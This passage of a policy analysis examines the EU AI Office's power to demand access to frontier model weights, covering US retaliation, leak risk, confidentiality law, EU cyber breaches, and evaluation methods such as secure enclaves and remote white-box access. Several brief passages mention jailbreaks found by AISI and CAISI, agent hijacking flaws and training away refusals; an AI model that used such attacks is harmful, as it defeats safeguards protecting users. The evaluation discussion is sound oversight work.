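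The US objection would probably depend more on which part of a model the AI Office demands than on the order itself. API access would be hard to describe as forced technology transfer, because OpenAI has already given the Commission a model voluntarily. An order for weights would fit both Greer's phrase and Trump's memorandum. A fine for refusing would be most like the cases in the table. A tenth of the maximum fine for Alphabet would be about as large as the fine that led Trump to announce an investigation in July 2026.

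Washington can also retaliate against individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. If it also barred the AI Office's evaluators, they could not work with a model's weights on the company's premises in California.

Tariffs would mostly hurt exporters in industries unrelated to AI. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom 冯 interviewed, considers this the most damaging feature of Section 301. French winemakers faced this risk in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on their wine because of France's tax on digital services.

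Member state governments worried about their exporters could press the Commission when it consults the AI Board before an evaluation, though they cannot veto the evaluation. If the US retaliated, the EU would need their support to respond. Its 2023 anti-coercion law allows it to restrict another country's goods, services or intellectual property rights when that country uses trade to force a change of policy. A qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has taken place.

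## What protects model weights and trade secrets after access is given

Nobody can undo the theft of model weights, whereas the EU and the US can settle a trade dispute and a court can make the Commission repay a fine. Companies therefore want to know how the Commission and its experts would protect material made available under an access decision, but the rules cover this only in general terms.

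### The leak objection

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and can train away its refusals. A thief who also gets the training code can learn how to build a similar model. Once the files are online, no court order will remove every copy.

BSA makes this argument most fully. It describes frontier weights as valuable targets for states and organised crime, and cites a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that catalogued 38 ways to attack them. It also sees a contradiction in requiring companies to guard their weights closely and then requiring them to give others access. BSA adds that if the EU can demand weights, governments with weaker security or hostile aims will demand them too. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected that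 the draft Implementing Regulation had no robust security rules for the Commission or its experts.

Model weights have leaked without hacking after developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on an internet forum. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a Mistral model.

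A second copy adds risk even if its holder is careful. Suppose the chance of theft in a given year is 2% at the company and 5% at the Commission, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 7%. Most of that risk would remain even if the company improved its own security.

This is a strong objection to sending a copy of the weights to Brussels, but a much weaker objection to letting evaluators work with them where they are already stored. BSA's claim that controlled API access would be enough is doubtful because, as Uuk points out, such tests can miss risks. But the secure environments that BSA also proposed could satisfy both sides if evaluators can examine the model's internals there.

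### The duty to keep secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*. The passage does not mention weights, but the weights of a closed model easily fit EU law's definition of a trade secret, which covers information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably well guarded.

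The article makes an exception where the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows disclosure, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An expert who exposed a danger that a company had hidden might rely on this exception, but it would be very hard to use as a defence for publishing the weights.

The second paragraph of Article 78 limits authorities to strictly necessary data and requires them to protect what they receive with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the Code repeats this duty for companies' model documentation. *Article 78 Confidentiality* notes that authorities must also delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

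Some critics think Article 78 protects companies too much. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that it sets a disproportionately high threshold for regulators, because the Act does not define "strictly necessary".

Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty also gives EU officials a personal duty not to disclose professional secrets, in particular information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. The European Commission can discipline officials who breach this duty. The Commission's Implementing Regulation extends the duty to independent experts, but the Commission cannot discipline them as it can its own staff. It can end an expert's appointment, and the company can sue the expert in a national court.

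A company can also seek damages from the EU. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half the damage suffered by Stanley Adams, an informant inside the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. Roche had identified him from documents the Commission handed over. The case shows that the duty of confidentiality has legal force, but damages would not make stolen weights secret again.

### Gaps in the rules

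The largest gap is that neither the AI Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a specific security standard for holding weights. Neither law requires the Commission to encrypt them, limit how many people can reach them, or keep them on machines with no internet connection. Article 14 of the Regulation requires companies to sign the documents they send electronically, which proves who sent them, but does not require encryption.

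The Code of Practice sets stricter rules for companies than those that apply to the Commission. It requires signatories to keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased systemic-risk model, and to encrypt those weights in storage and in transit. The Commission could adopt the same rules for itself without changing any law.

The vague standard also makes damages harder to win. To get compensation, a company generally has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it. Such a breach would be much easier to prove if the rule required the weights to be encrypted than if it required "adequate measures".

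CCIA Europe asked for a security provision modelled on Article 32 of the EU's data protection law, which mentions encryption and regular testing. The Commission did not add one, but it expressly applied the duties in Article 78(2) of the AI Act to independent experts. This should meet CCIA Europe's separate request for a duty to delete data.

The association also wanted security measures to be compulsory for experts and verified before their appointment. Under the adopted text, the Commission must "take into account and assess" whether an expert has security protocols or access to them, and the expert must promise to maintain appropriate ones. The Commission could therefore appoint an expert whose protocols it considered weak.

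Members of the scientific panel face stricter rules than other experts. They must sign a confidentiality declaration and follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information, according to Springlex's *Article 13 Confidentiality*. The Implementing Regulation does not repeat those rules for an evaluator chosen from outside the panel.

The Commission could close much of this gap by treating the weights as EU classified information, on the ground that their theft would harm the EU or its member states. At the higher levels of classification, only people with a security clearance could handle them, and only on approved systems. This would be a sensible precaution for a model that can find unknown software flaws, but the Implementing Regulation does not require it.

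The Regulation also does not require the Commission or an expert to tell a provider about a breach. EU institutions must report significant incidents to CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service, within 24 hours. A company whose weights had been stolen would need to know just as quickly, so it should ask the Commission to make prompt notice a condition of access.

### Who can see the file

Much of the Regulation's detail on business secrets concerns the Commission's case file. Article 9 applies to information obtained for proceedings that could lead to a fine, once the Commission has opened them. An evaluation will often take place before proceedings open, when the company has the general protection of Article 78 but not the procedure in Article 9.

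The Commission must warn a company before it discloses something the company considers confidential. The company has one week to object. If it objects, the Commission can disclose the information only after issuing a reasoned decision and waiting at least another week, during which the company can ask the General Court to intervene. CCIA Europe considered one week too short for a large number of documents, but the Commission kept it. When the Commission asks, companies must also mark what is confidential and explain why, or the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

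The gap in protection before proceedings open is probably small in practice. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before it shows the company's business secrets to a complainant. The same reasoning should apply to material from an evaluation.

Access to the file creates a different risk. Suppose the Commission opens a case against OpenAI and asks Google how it protects its models, for comparison. Google's answers would be on the file, and OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read them in full. OpenAI would have to name these people in advance, and none of them could be its employees. The Commission could also require them to read the documents at its offices.

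If someone with access to the file joined OpenAI or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they would have to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer had access to the documents. The Regulation doesn't forbid the move, and the person would still remember what they had read. CCIA Europe wanted access limited to those who need to know. Leaving weights and source code off the file is the surest way to keep these readers from seeing them.

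### The security record of the EU institutions

Two breaches in 2026 give companies good reason to worry about the Commission holding copies of their model weights or trade secrets. The first, in March, affected a cloud account behind the Commission's public websites. CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026) traces it to Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the tampered version through a normal update.

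The intruder obtained a key to the account on 19 March, and the Commission's security team received its first alerts five days later. The Commission then blocked access, but the intruder had already taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails. An extortion group published the data on 28 March. The data related to up to 71 clients of the web hosting service, 42 of them inside the Commission. CERT-EU found no sign that the intruder had moved to other accounts, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

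Weights barely compress, so 91.7 gigabytes would hold a model with about 92 billion parameters at one byte each. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, so stealing it at the same precision would mean moving more than four times as much data. A larger theft would be easier to notice, since unusual traffic was one of the signs that alerted the Commission. But an intruder with five undisturbed days could take a very large file.

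The second attack did reach internal systems. The Commission detected it on 22 October, and it disrupted several applications, including the platform for staff salaries and leave, for about ten days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools. On 23 November it warned users of its EU Academy training site that names and email addresses had leaked. Its spokesman declined to confirm that the attack was under control, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

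On the same day, Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected hackers backed by China. If the suspicion is right, the attackers have perhaps the strongest motive of any group to steal an American company's weights. None of these accounts mentions the AI Office's files, so the attacks are evidence about the Commission's general security and not about how it would guard a model.

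Hackers have stolen a company's secrets from an EU regulator before. In December 2020, the drug company BioNTech disclosed that intruders had accessed documents about the vaccine it developed with Pfizer. The documents were on a server at the European Medicines Agency, which was reviewing the vaccine. The thieves manipulated some of the data to undermine trust in vaccines and then leaked it, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022).

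The auditors surveyed 65 EU bodies and concluded that their preparedness did not match the threats. Significant incidents had increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021, yet only 38 bodies had a computer security strategy or plan approved by senior management. Of the seven bodies that the auditors examined closely, only the Commission had structured procedures for checking whether its departments followed its security rules. But only five departments were using the tool built for this, so the Commission had no overall picture of compliance.

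Binding cybersecurity rules for all EU bodies followed in 2023. According to the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the EU bodies met all of that year's deadlines, including one for assessing their own weaknesses. The number of significant incidents fell, with eight confirmed by early November, but state-sponsored groups from at least four countries were still breaking in. An earlier assessment had found that the EU institutions would need about 75% more cybersecurity staff by 2027, which the board thought might be hard to achieve.

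Both the audit and the 2025 risk assessments left out classified systems. The Commission could keep weights on an isolated system that is much better protected than its websites or staff platform. It would have to show companies that such a system exists, because its record on ordinary systems is not good enough for them to take its word.

### Ways to inspect a model without copying it

Evaluators have at least three ways to work with a model's weights without holding a copy. Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation allows all of them, since the Commission chooses the means of access.

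| Method | Who holds the weights | What could still leak | What the evaluators give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in Brussels | The provider and the Commission | The whole model | Very little, if they have enough computing power |
| Testing on the provider's premises | The provider | Whatever evaluators remember or smuggle out | Privacy, time and some of their own tools |
| Remote white-box interface | The provider | Details of the model that the results reveal | Experiments that the interface does not support |
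| Secure enclave | The machine's host, in encrypted form | Whatever a flaw in the hardware exposes | The freedom to change tests quickly |

Evaluators can test a model on the provider's premises, in a controlled room, using the company's machines under its usual security measures. They can do almost anything they could do with a copy, including training the model further. The room could be in Europe, since many leading models already run in data centres there, and evaluators could work with the weights without creating a copy in a new place. The main drawback is that the tests are less independent, because the company owns the machines and could watch.

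With remote white-box access, evaluators send instructions, such as "record the activations at layer 40 while the model processes this text", to the provider's machines, which carry them out and return the result. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already offers this kind of access to large models with public weights. Article 2 comes close to describing this method when it mentions access to "inspect and modify the system state".

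The provider can also limit how much data leaves its machines. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to take a one-terabyte set of weights, while evaluators could still receive more text than they could read. Activations are harder to export under this limit. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 numbers at each layer, stored at two bytes per number, generates two megabytes for every token, which would take 16 seconds to send. The evaluators would therefore have to analyze activations on the provider's machines and collect only the conclusions.

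Even limited outputs can reveal part of a model's weights. In 2024 researchers used OpenAI's API to recover one complete layer of each of two older models for less than $20. One layer is far less than a whole model, but a provider would still have reason to restrict some queries, as long as this did not materially impede the evaluation.

CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave providers no chance to suggest secure ways of sending live data. Under Article 14 of the adopted text, the Commission may invite such suggestions but does not have to.

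A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip issues a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. The provider checks that statement before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and the evaluators check it before sending their tests. The provider then doesn't see the tests, and the evaluators can't copy the model. This would also settle much of the dispute over logs, because the provider could record that the evaluators had connected without learning what they asked.

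OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. But the test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works for a frontier model. Both sides also have to approve the program in advance, which makes it harder for evaluators to follow up an unexpected result. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat the protections of several leading chips with equipment costing under $1,000, so an enclave would still need to be in a guarded building.

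For most evaluations, a remote interface or a room at the provider's site looks like the best choice today. If the provider offers either one and it supports the planned tests, the Commission would struggle to explain why it needs a copy of the model.

### What earlier source-code inspections showed

Governments have inspected foreign companies' software before without taking it away. In June 2015 Microsoft opened a Transparency Center in Brussels, where government experts can examine the source code of products such as Windows in a secure facility but cannot take a copy. Microsoft already ran a similar centre in the United States. Visitors publish very little about what they find, so the centres provide some evidence that this arrangement is workable, but less that it uncovers flaws.

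Britain was much more open about the results of its Huawei inspections. In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese company, set up a centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it sold to British telecoms networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff had British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw the centre and published annual reports.

The staff found serious problems. In 2019 the board reported that one product contained 70 full copies of a common security component, in four versions, some of them old. The board could give only limited assurance that the risks to Britain's networks were under control. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. Inspectors on a company's payroll could therefore produce damaging findings, at least when a government vetted them and supervised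 their work.

The centre also could not easily confirm that it was inspecting the right software. In 2018 the board warned that nobody could be sure the source code in Banbury was the code used to build the programs running in British networks. An AI provider could create the same problem without meaning to, because companies update their models often and the version evaluators inspect may not be the one on sale.

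Evaluators can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, to check that the weights they are examining are the ones the provider runs for customers. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The provider would record the fingerprint of the weights it runs for customers, and the evaluators would compare it with one they compute themselves. They would also need to send the same prompts to the model they are examining and to the public product and compare the answers, because the fingerprints could match even if the provider had recorded the wrong file. The Commission can write both checks into the conditions of access.

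## Whether trailing in frontier AI weakens the EU's demand

The Commission needs skilled people to carry out checks like these, and most people with experience of frontier models work for the companies it would be checking. A region that trails in AI also has no comparable model to offer access to in return, and American companies may suspect that its regulator wants to help their European competitors.

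### How far behind the EU is

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average. Mistral, the strongest developer in the EU, publishes the weights of its largest models, but the best models with public weights are Chinese, so Mistral is probably more than seven months behind the leading American models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) calls the EU "a distant third" in AI.

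The EU also has much less computing power. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance, China had about 15%, and the rest of the world, including the EU, had roughly a tenth. The survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the shares are approximate. EUbusiness reported in November 2026 that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI had proposed raising Europe's share to 15% by 2030.

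That month Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for a total of about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion), according to Xinhua. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) notes that Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, and its models still did not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, adds that the EU had scaled down its earlier gigafactory plans.

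However, testing a model takes far less computing power than building one. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, so 11 of them could hold a one-terabyte set of weights. Evaluators would need more chips to run the model quickly or train it further, but still only a small fraction of JUPITER's. If they worked on the provider's premises, they could use the provider's chips.

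### The AI Office's staff and budget

The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A month earlier, Virkkunen had put the number at more than 40, out of over 140 in the whole AI Office, and said most of them had technical backgrounds, Agence Europe reported. The two figures may reflect different ways of counting.

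A second unit, which handles regulation and compliance, brought the total to 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McNeil reported that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies, but Politis says the Commission expected about 40 posts to become available during 2027. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have about 110 people. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units.

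As a rough estimate, if half of the unit's 36 people did only evaluations, in teams of six, and each evaluation took three months, the unit could complete 12 a year. That would be one for each of the 12 developers in Epoch AI's count of the largest models, but not enough to examine every major release. The other 18 people would have to handle everything else, including incident reports and companies' safety frameworks.

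Hiring at the AI Office has been slow. The office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not fill that post until the summer of 2026.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives several reasons why the office struggles to recruit. Recent advertisements offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Applicants have to be EU citizens, and hiring takes so many months that some accept other jobs while they wait. Many European experts prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. At least two of the office's staff moved to Britain's AISI in 2025.

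The AI Office's new lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system behaves as its designers intended. His work includes systems whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. This experience is useful for judging what a test result proves, though nobody can yet verify a whole frontier model this way.

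Transformer puts the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million AISI started with. The office can also buy expertise, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, with separate contracts on subjects such as cyber offence and loss of control. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

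### Whether the office could use deep access

White-box access is the hardest kind to use well, because evaluators need practice to build a reliable probe or search for a jailbreak with gradients. If the Commission ordered access to a model's weights and its evaluators ran only tests they could have run through an API, it would take on the security risk and political friction without any benefit.

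A company could even challenge the order on the ground that nobody on the evaluation team can use the access. The Implementing Regulation requires access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and access the team can't use doesn't serve those aims. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a court who would do the work and which tests they planned.

The office also depends on companies' ideas of what a good test is. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers' own criteria and internal know-how still partly determine what compliance and frontier safety mean. For example, a company must decide when it has tested a model enough to call the result conclusive. If it stops after two weeks, a regulator that has never run such a test will struggle to explain why the test should have taken four. Martino Lena proposes a public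 taxonomy of such decisions, so that companies would have to disclose what they decided but could still decide for themselves.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The teams could learn how the companies work, which is hard to learn from documents. Their members could also come to share the companies' assumptions, or leave to work for them.

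However, building a model and testing one are different skills. Companies use METR and Apollo Research as outside evaluators, though neither has ever built a frontier model. European evaluators can also practise white-box methods on models with public weights, which Shamir describes as only months behind the best closed models.

The office does have some people with the right background. Transformer reports that the office's safety unit recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. The office can also appoint experts from the scientific panel, which includes people with experience in frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The shortage of skills therefore limits the number of deep evaluations the office can do at once more than its ability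 to do one. If it can manage only a few, it should save them for cases where an API test would leave an important question open.

Trailing in AI also makes testing harder for the EU, because evaluators increasingly use AI to write and grade their tests. The best tool for testing an OpenAI model might be an Anthropic model, but using it could mean sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. The office could instead run a Mistral model or another model with public weights on its own machines, but it would then be using a weaker tool.

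### Having no comparable model to open in return

Inspections between rivals are often mutual. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Each side had a reason to treat the other's inspectors fairly, because its own inspectors would need the same treatment.

The EU cannot offer that kind of exchange for frontier models. If the Commission asked to examine the weights of OpenAI's best model, the US government could ask to examine Mistral's models in return, but anyone can already download the weights of many of them. Granting European evaluators an export licence would therefore give American officials little access they don't already have.

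Trailing in frontier AI does not weaken the EU's demand legally, because Article 92 does not make access conditional on an exchange. In practice, having no model to offer in return matters mainly if the company is willing to comply but its government is not.

The EU has other things to bargain with. Shamir notes that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, where ASML is based. ASML is the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. AI companies also need more computing power than they have. Anthropic, for example, tightened usage limits in March 2026 and by May had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at xAI's Colossus data centre. Shamir suggests that the EU could gain leverage by hosting American models in new European data centres.

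A reader commenting on Shamir's article pointed out a weakness in that suggestion. The US order of June 2026 applied to foreign staff inside American companies as well as to users abroad. The US government controlled the companies themselves, so it could have cut off a model running in Europe just as easily.

Useful test findings may be worth more to a company than access to another company's model. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take control of it in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If the AI Office could regularly find problems that companies had missed, companies would have a reason to cooperate before it issued an order. The Office first needs the skilled staff to find them.

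### Suspicion that the demand serves European companies

Critics can point to some of the EU's own actions. McNeil describes the enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition, and notes that in the same week the EU fined big technology companies and announced record investment in its own AI infrastructure. Virkkunen is responsible for both technological sovereignty and the AI Act.

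The AI Office both supervises American companies and promotes AI in Europe, and Abate's job covers model assessment as well as innovation. Even supporters of enforcement sometimes mix the two aims. The civil society groups that called for full enforcement in November 2026 argued that their proposals would benefit European companies, according to Uuk's summary of their open letter.

A region that is behind also has more to gain from its competitors' secrets. Details of how a leading company trains its models could save Mistral months of work, while Anthropic would probably learn less from Mistral. Despite the duty of secrecy, a company may worry that an evaluator will later take a job at a European developer.

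However, there are good reasons to doubt the suspicion. Mistral would need far more computing power to catch up even if the Commission drove an American competitor out of the market. Many European companies use American models and would lose from such a withdrawal. In the spring of 2026 the Commission was also trying to get Europe more access to Mythos, an American model.

Countries that lead in AI face the same suspicion. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, performed worse and were less secure than American ones in its tests. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. His comments gave Chinese readers a reason to distrust the tests, even if the tests were sound.

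The Commission could reduce the suspicion by giving Mistral's models the same tests as American ones and publishing the results together. It could also separate the staff who evaluate models from those who promote European AI. Neither step would help much if commissioners then cited a critical evaluation of an American model as a reason to buy European products.

### What AISI gets without a power to compel

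Britain shows that a government can test frontier models early without a law like the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. AISI can pay more than the normal civil service and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs.

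AISI also hired quickly from the start, recruiting people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier companies in less than three months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The AI Office, by contrast, still lacked a head of AI safety and a lead scientific adviser after more than 100 days.

AISI depends on companies' consent, and at first they were slow to give it. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several developers agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most of the leading ones had not given the institute a model before release. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI together. The British government has since signed broader cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

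AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. In every system it examined, AISI found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. For biological misuse requests, its experts took about 10 minutes to find such a jailbreak in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Voluntary access can therefore produce useful evidence, including evidence that embarrasses the companies.

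Britain is an imperfect example of a country without a leading developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although an American company owns it. AISI can therefore recruit people with frontier experience without asking them to move, whereas Brussels has no comparable company nearby.

CAISI has a different advantage because it belongs to the Commerce Department. The department ordered the export controls of June 2026, so companies now have a strong reason to stay on good terms with CAISI. Its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, reached in August 2024 when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, were voluntary and gave it access to their models before and after release.

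| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes, through a Commission decision |
| Leading developers nearby | Google DeepMind, under US ownership | Most of the world's leaders | None |
| How it has obtained models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | No access decision publicly known |
| Tests before release | Since 2024 | Since 2024 | None publicly known |

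### What the order of access suggests

US agencies have usually seen new models first, AISI soon afterwards and EU bodies later. For example, AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026, while ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5 until September.

AISI's expertise is one possible explanation, because it gives companies useful findings. Another is Britain's alliance with the United States. The United States shares intelligence more closely with Britain than with most EU governments, so American officials may trust AISI to keep a dangerous model secret. Britain has both advantages, and AISI also started earlier than the AI Office, so comparing Britain with the EU cannot show which of these matters most.

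The White House's request in September 2026 gives better evidence because AISI was just as skilled after it as before. AISI still did not get Anthropic's new Mythos 5.1, so expertise was not enough once Washington objected. The long alliance did not prevent the objection either, although it may have helped bring about the reversal that the Telegraph reported in October.

Canada would be a useful comparison because it belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain but has a smaller and newer AI safety institute. If American companies gave models to Canada as early as to Britain, the alliance would look more important than expertise. If they made Canada wait as long as the EU, expertise would look more important.

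None of these cases involved legal compulsion. AISI has no power to compel access, and the EU bodies got theirs by agreement. Learning what the power adds would require a case in which a company refused a voluntary request and then received an access decision. The early British experience gives some reason to want the power, because companies took about a year to turn a public promise into regular tests before release.

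The AI Office could make up for some of its weaknesses by working with AISI. Their mandates overlap, and *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible relationships between them into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Sharing test methods should be fairly easy. Christoph notes that an international network whose members include the EU, Britain and the United States is already developing common approaches. Sharing results is harder, because companies may stop giving AISI early access if its findings could lead to an EU fine.

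### Medicines, aircraft and online platforms

Regulators routinely inspect foreign products that their own countries do not make. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects factories in India and can block a medicine from the American market if the factory refuses inspection. Singapore and Australia do not build airliners, but after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, they suspended flights of the model on 12 March 2019, a day before the United States did.

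The aircraft example supports the Commission's power to remove a model from the market better than its power to examine one. Singapore and Australia could stop the flights without understanding the fault in detail. The authorities that examine an airliner's design most closely are mostly in places that build airliners, such as the United States and the EU. Many other countries rely heavily on their work. If AI models were treated the same way, the EU would normally rely on American tests of American models.

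But relying on the home regulator has its own risks. The US aviation authority let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. European regulators insisted on their own review before they let the aircraft fly again. They had the engineers to do it, partly because Europe builds Airbus planes.

A company must prove to the authorities that a new medicine's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it in the EU, but it can sell a general-purpose AI model without approval, so the Commission has to ask for evidence afterwards. Medicine regulators have also had agreed methods for clinical trials for decades, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

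The European Medicines Agency also differs from the AI Office in how it is funded. It gets about nine-tenths of its budget from fees, mostly paid by drug companies, so its income grows with its work. Providers pay no such fee under the AI Act.

Cooperation between governments also makes these inspections easier. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, which saves both a lot of travel. The US government, however, has restricted access to frontier models even for close allies. An evaluator with a copy of a model's weights can also run the model immediately, whereas a medicine inspector cannot leave with the means to make the drug for millions of people.

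Online platforms are a closer comparison. The EU has no social network to rival the American and Chinese ones, but the Commission enforces the DSA against them. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect, and in January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommendation system and access to some of the company's technical interfaces. The Commission could make these technical demands of an American company without a European equivalent to offer in return.

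The DSA team was better prepared for this than the AI Office. Christoph notes that the team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. The DSA also lets the Commission charge the largest platforms for the cost of supervising them. Even so, the Commission first fined X two years after opening the case, and in January 2026 it was still investigating X's recommendation system.
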